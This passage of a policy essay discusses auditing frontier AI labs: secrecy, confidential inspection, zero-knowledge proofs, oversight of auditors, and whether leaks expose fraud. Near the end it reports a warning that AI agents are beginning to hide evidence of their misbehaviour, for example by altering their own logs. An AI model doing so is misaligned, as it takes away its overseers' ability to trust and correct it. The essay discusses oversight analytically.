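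Auditors can learn only so much from records of past decisions, because the next decision may be far larger than any of them. A chief executive who delayed a model by a month when rivals were well behind may behave differently when a rival is a week ahead, and he may not know in advance what he would do.

For research closure, an auditor can check the lab's records of who opened which document and whether anyone reviews them. But no audit can track what researchers remember. Those who move to another company still know what worked and, just as usefully, what didn't, and they may give away an idea by asking a well-informed question. RAND's warning that a short conversation can leak a method applies to everything a lab has told its staff, and nobody logs the conversations they have outside work.

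An audit would change the security assessment most. Outsiders now have to guess whether the labs are at SL3. An inspector could go through RAND's measures one by one, read penetration testers' reports, and establish how many copies of the weights exist and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. The inspector still couldn't rule out a theft that left no trace.

The same difficulty arises with models that a lab doesn't declare. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find those by accounting for a company's computing power and looking for large unexplained gaps. The accounting has to be very good. If a lab's chips can perform 10^28 operations in a year and the auditor can explain 98% of them, the unexplained 2% is 2 × 10^26, enough for two models at the threshold where the California and Illinois laws begin to apply.

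An audit cannot verify a lab's sincerity, even in principle, but it can observe the effects of sincerity. An auditor can check whether bonuses depend on launch dates, how much the lab spends on projects with no commercial return, and whether its private papers match its public statements. Anthropic's August risk report would have narrowly failed the last test. But staff write differently when they know inspectors will read their memos, as the Federal Reserve's experience with transcripts suggests. Over time, inspectors would learn less from the files, even as the files became more impressive.

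A board's sincerity may matter less than it seems. A board that delays a model because it fears lawsuits protects the public as well as one that cares about the public, until the legal risk disappears. Even if outsiders can't tell why a board delayed a model, they can find out whether the legal risk remains.

Alignment mindset is hard to audit because inspectors may not be able to recognize it. Records could show that a safety researcher has real authority, for instance because her objections stopped three training runs last year, but not that she objected to the right runs. If Yudkowsky's doubts about ordinary inspectors are justified, a panel of them might give its best marks to a lab with thorough paperwork and mediocre ideas. People who doubt that a deeper mindset exists will not see this as a gap, so the question stays open partly because experts disagree about what inspectors should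 look for.

An auditor could easily check a lab's computing power and money, which leave excellent records. Yudkowsky's resources criterion, however, is a lead of a year or more over less cautious rivals, so it also depends on what those rivals have. METR's November report revealed three Anthropic models that outsiders had not known about. If every lab has such models, an auditor inside one lab could measure its abilities precisely and still misjudge its lead by months. Only simultaneous audits of the main competitors, including Chinese ones, would settle whether a lab has that lead.

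### Why a better lab may show outsiders less

Two of the six criteria require a lab to keep secrets. A lab that met them fully would be better by Yudkowsky's standard, but the public would know less about it, because it would publish no methods, admit few people to its most sensitive projects and say little about its defences.

This makes a lab's silence harder to interpret. In an earlier example, 10% of insecure labs and 5% of secure ones published no statement about their security, so silence was evidence that a lab was insecure. If 10% of secure labs also stay silent, silence is not evidence either way. If secure labs stay silent more often than insecure ones, silence is evidence that a lab is secure. An outsider who doesn't know how labs choose what to conceal can't be sure whether silence is evidence for or against a lab's security, let alone how strong that evidence is.

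Secrecy and outside verification conflict only in part. Labs keep research unpublished to protect ideas, and they use security to protect weights and the details of their defences. Neither purpose requires a lab to hide who may stop a release, how often anyone has done so, when an outside team last tried to break in, or what staff may tell evaluators, and security does not justify refusing questions about the lab's board.

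That leaves facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of danger, such as the design of a new model and the computing power behind it.

One proposal is to have a trusted inspector check these facts in confidence. Arms control offers the best precedent. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. They got a reliable answer to a narrow question without learning how the warheads were built. An inspector could similarly count the copies of a model's weights without receiving one.

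Cryptography may eventually help answer harder questions. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. A lab could publish a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, and later prove that customers are using that exact model. Brundage and colleagues report an early trial of confidential evaluation involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it used only small models outside normal operation. Zero-knowledge methods are still far too slow for frontier models. A proof also establishes only the specific statement being proved, so it could confirm that a lab ran a test correctly on the right model even if the test was useless.

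Confidential inspection adds a security risk that its supporters sometimes overlook. If a lab limits access to its weights to 30 people and then grants the same access to six inspectors, it has 20% more people who could be bribed, hacked or careless. Most inspections don't need that access, and restrictions like those in the Illinois law reduce the risk. But the restrictions also slow inspectors down, and an auditor who isn't allowed to take notes will miss more.

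Sceptics answer that confidential inspection only moves the problem, because the public must now trust the inspector instead of the lab. They have some historical support. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The inspectors were honest, but they could visit only the sites Iraq had declared, which is the portfolio blindness that Brundage and colleagues warn about. EY audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

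Audits can help even if, as sceptics point out, they only move trust from the lab to the inspector, because some people are easier to trust than others. Take the invented break-in test from earlier, which 90% of secure labs pass and 20% of insecure ones. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the inspector would report a pass whatever happened. A reported pass would still be well worth having, because it would raise the outsider's belief that the lab is secure from 50% to 72%, compared with 82% if the inspector were beyond doubt.

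If a second inspector ran a separate test and also reported a pass, the belief would rise to 87%, provided the reasons for doubting the two inspectors are unrelated. If both are suspect for the same reason, such as hoping to be invited back, the belief reaches only 79%. So the number of evaluators a lab admits matters less than whether they depend on the lab in the same way. At AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues want funding to come from someone other than the lab.

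A separate body can also inspect the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board examines samples of financial audits and publishes what it finds. In its 2023 inspections, it found that the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits examined. The public learned this without seeing any company's confidential accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, which could have a different auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Readers would then know more about how reliable AI auditors are in general, but not whether a particular lab's auditor was right.

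### Do leaks already do the job?

Some people doubt that labs need auditors to look for fraud, because large deceptions are hard to sustain. Information about frontier labs often gets out. The press reported OpenAI's exit terms about a month after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign them. The Information reported on Astra's design while OpenAI wanted it kept quiet. Musk's lawsuit made Sutskever's memo public, and share offerings have forced labs to disclose voting arrangements that were private for years.

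Staff also move between labs often. If 50 people know a secret and a fifth of those remaining leave each year, 18 have left after two years. All of them must keep quiet, including any who now work for a competitor and those who left angry. Nondisclosure agreements and unsold shares discourage them from talking, but a lab that planned to fake its safety tests or hide a whole programme of dangerous models would need hundreds of people to cooperate for years, including some who had joined because they were worried about AI.

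This argument makes a huge fraud at a leading lab improbable, and it supports the recommendation to aim for AAL-2 first. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, which is fair for claims that hundreds of employees could contradict.

Leaks are a weaker check on secrets that few people share. A lab's head of security could conceal a break-in with the help of a handful of colleagues, and a chief executive can mislead a board without any help. Even a fairly large secret can last. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for about six years with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. No employee exposed it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, and the company admitted the cheating in 2015. Leaks can also be slow. The public did not learn of the 2023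 break-in at OpenAI for over a year, even though the whole staff knew.

A leak also might not expose deception by a model, because employees might not know about it. METR has warned that AI agents are beginning to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and an agent could do this by altering its own logs.

People can also leak only what they know, and for eleven months nobody at Anthropic noticed the gap in its classifiers. An auditor who sent a few forbidden requests through a contractor's account could have found it in an afternoon.
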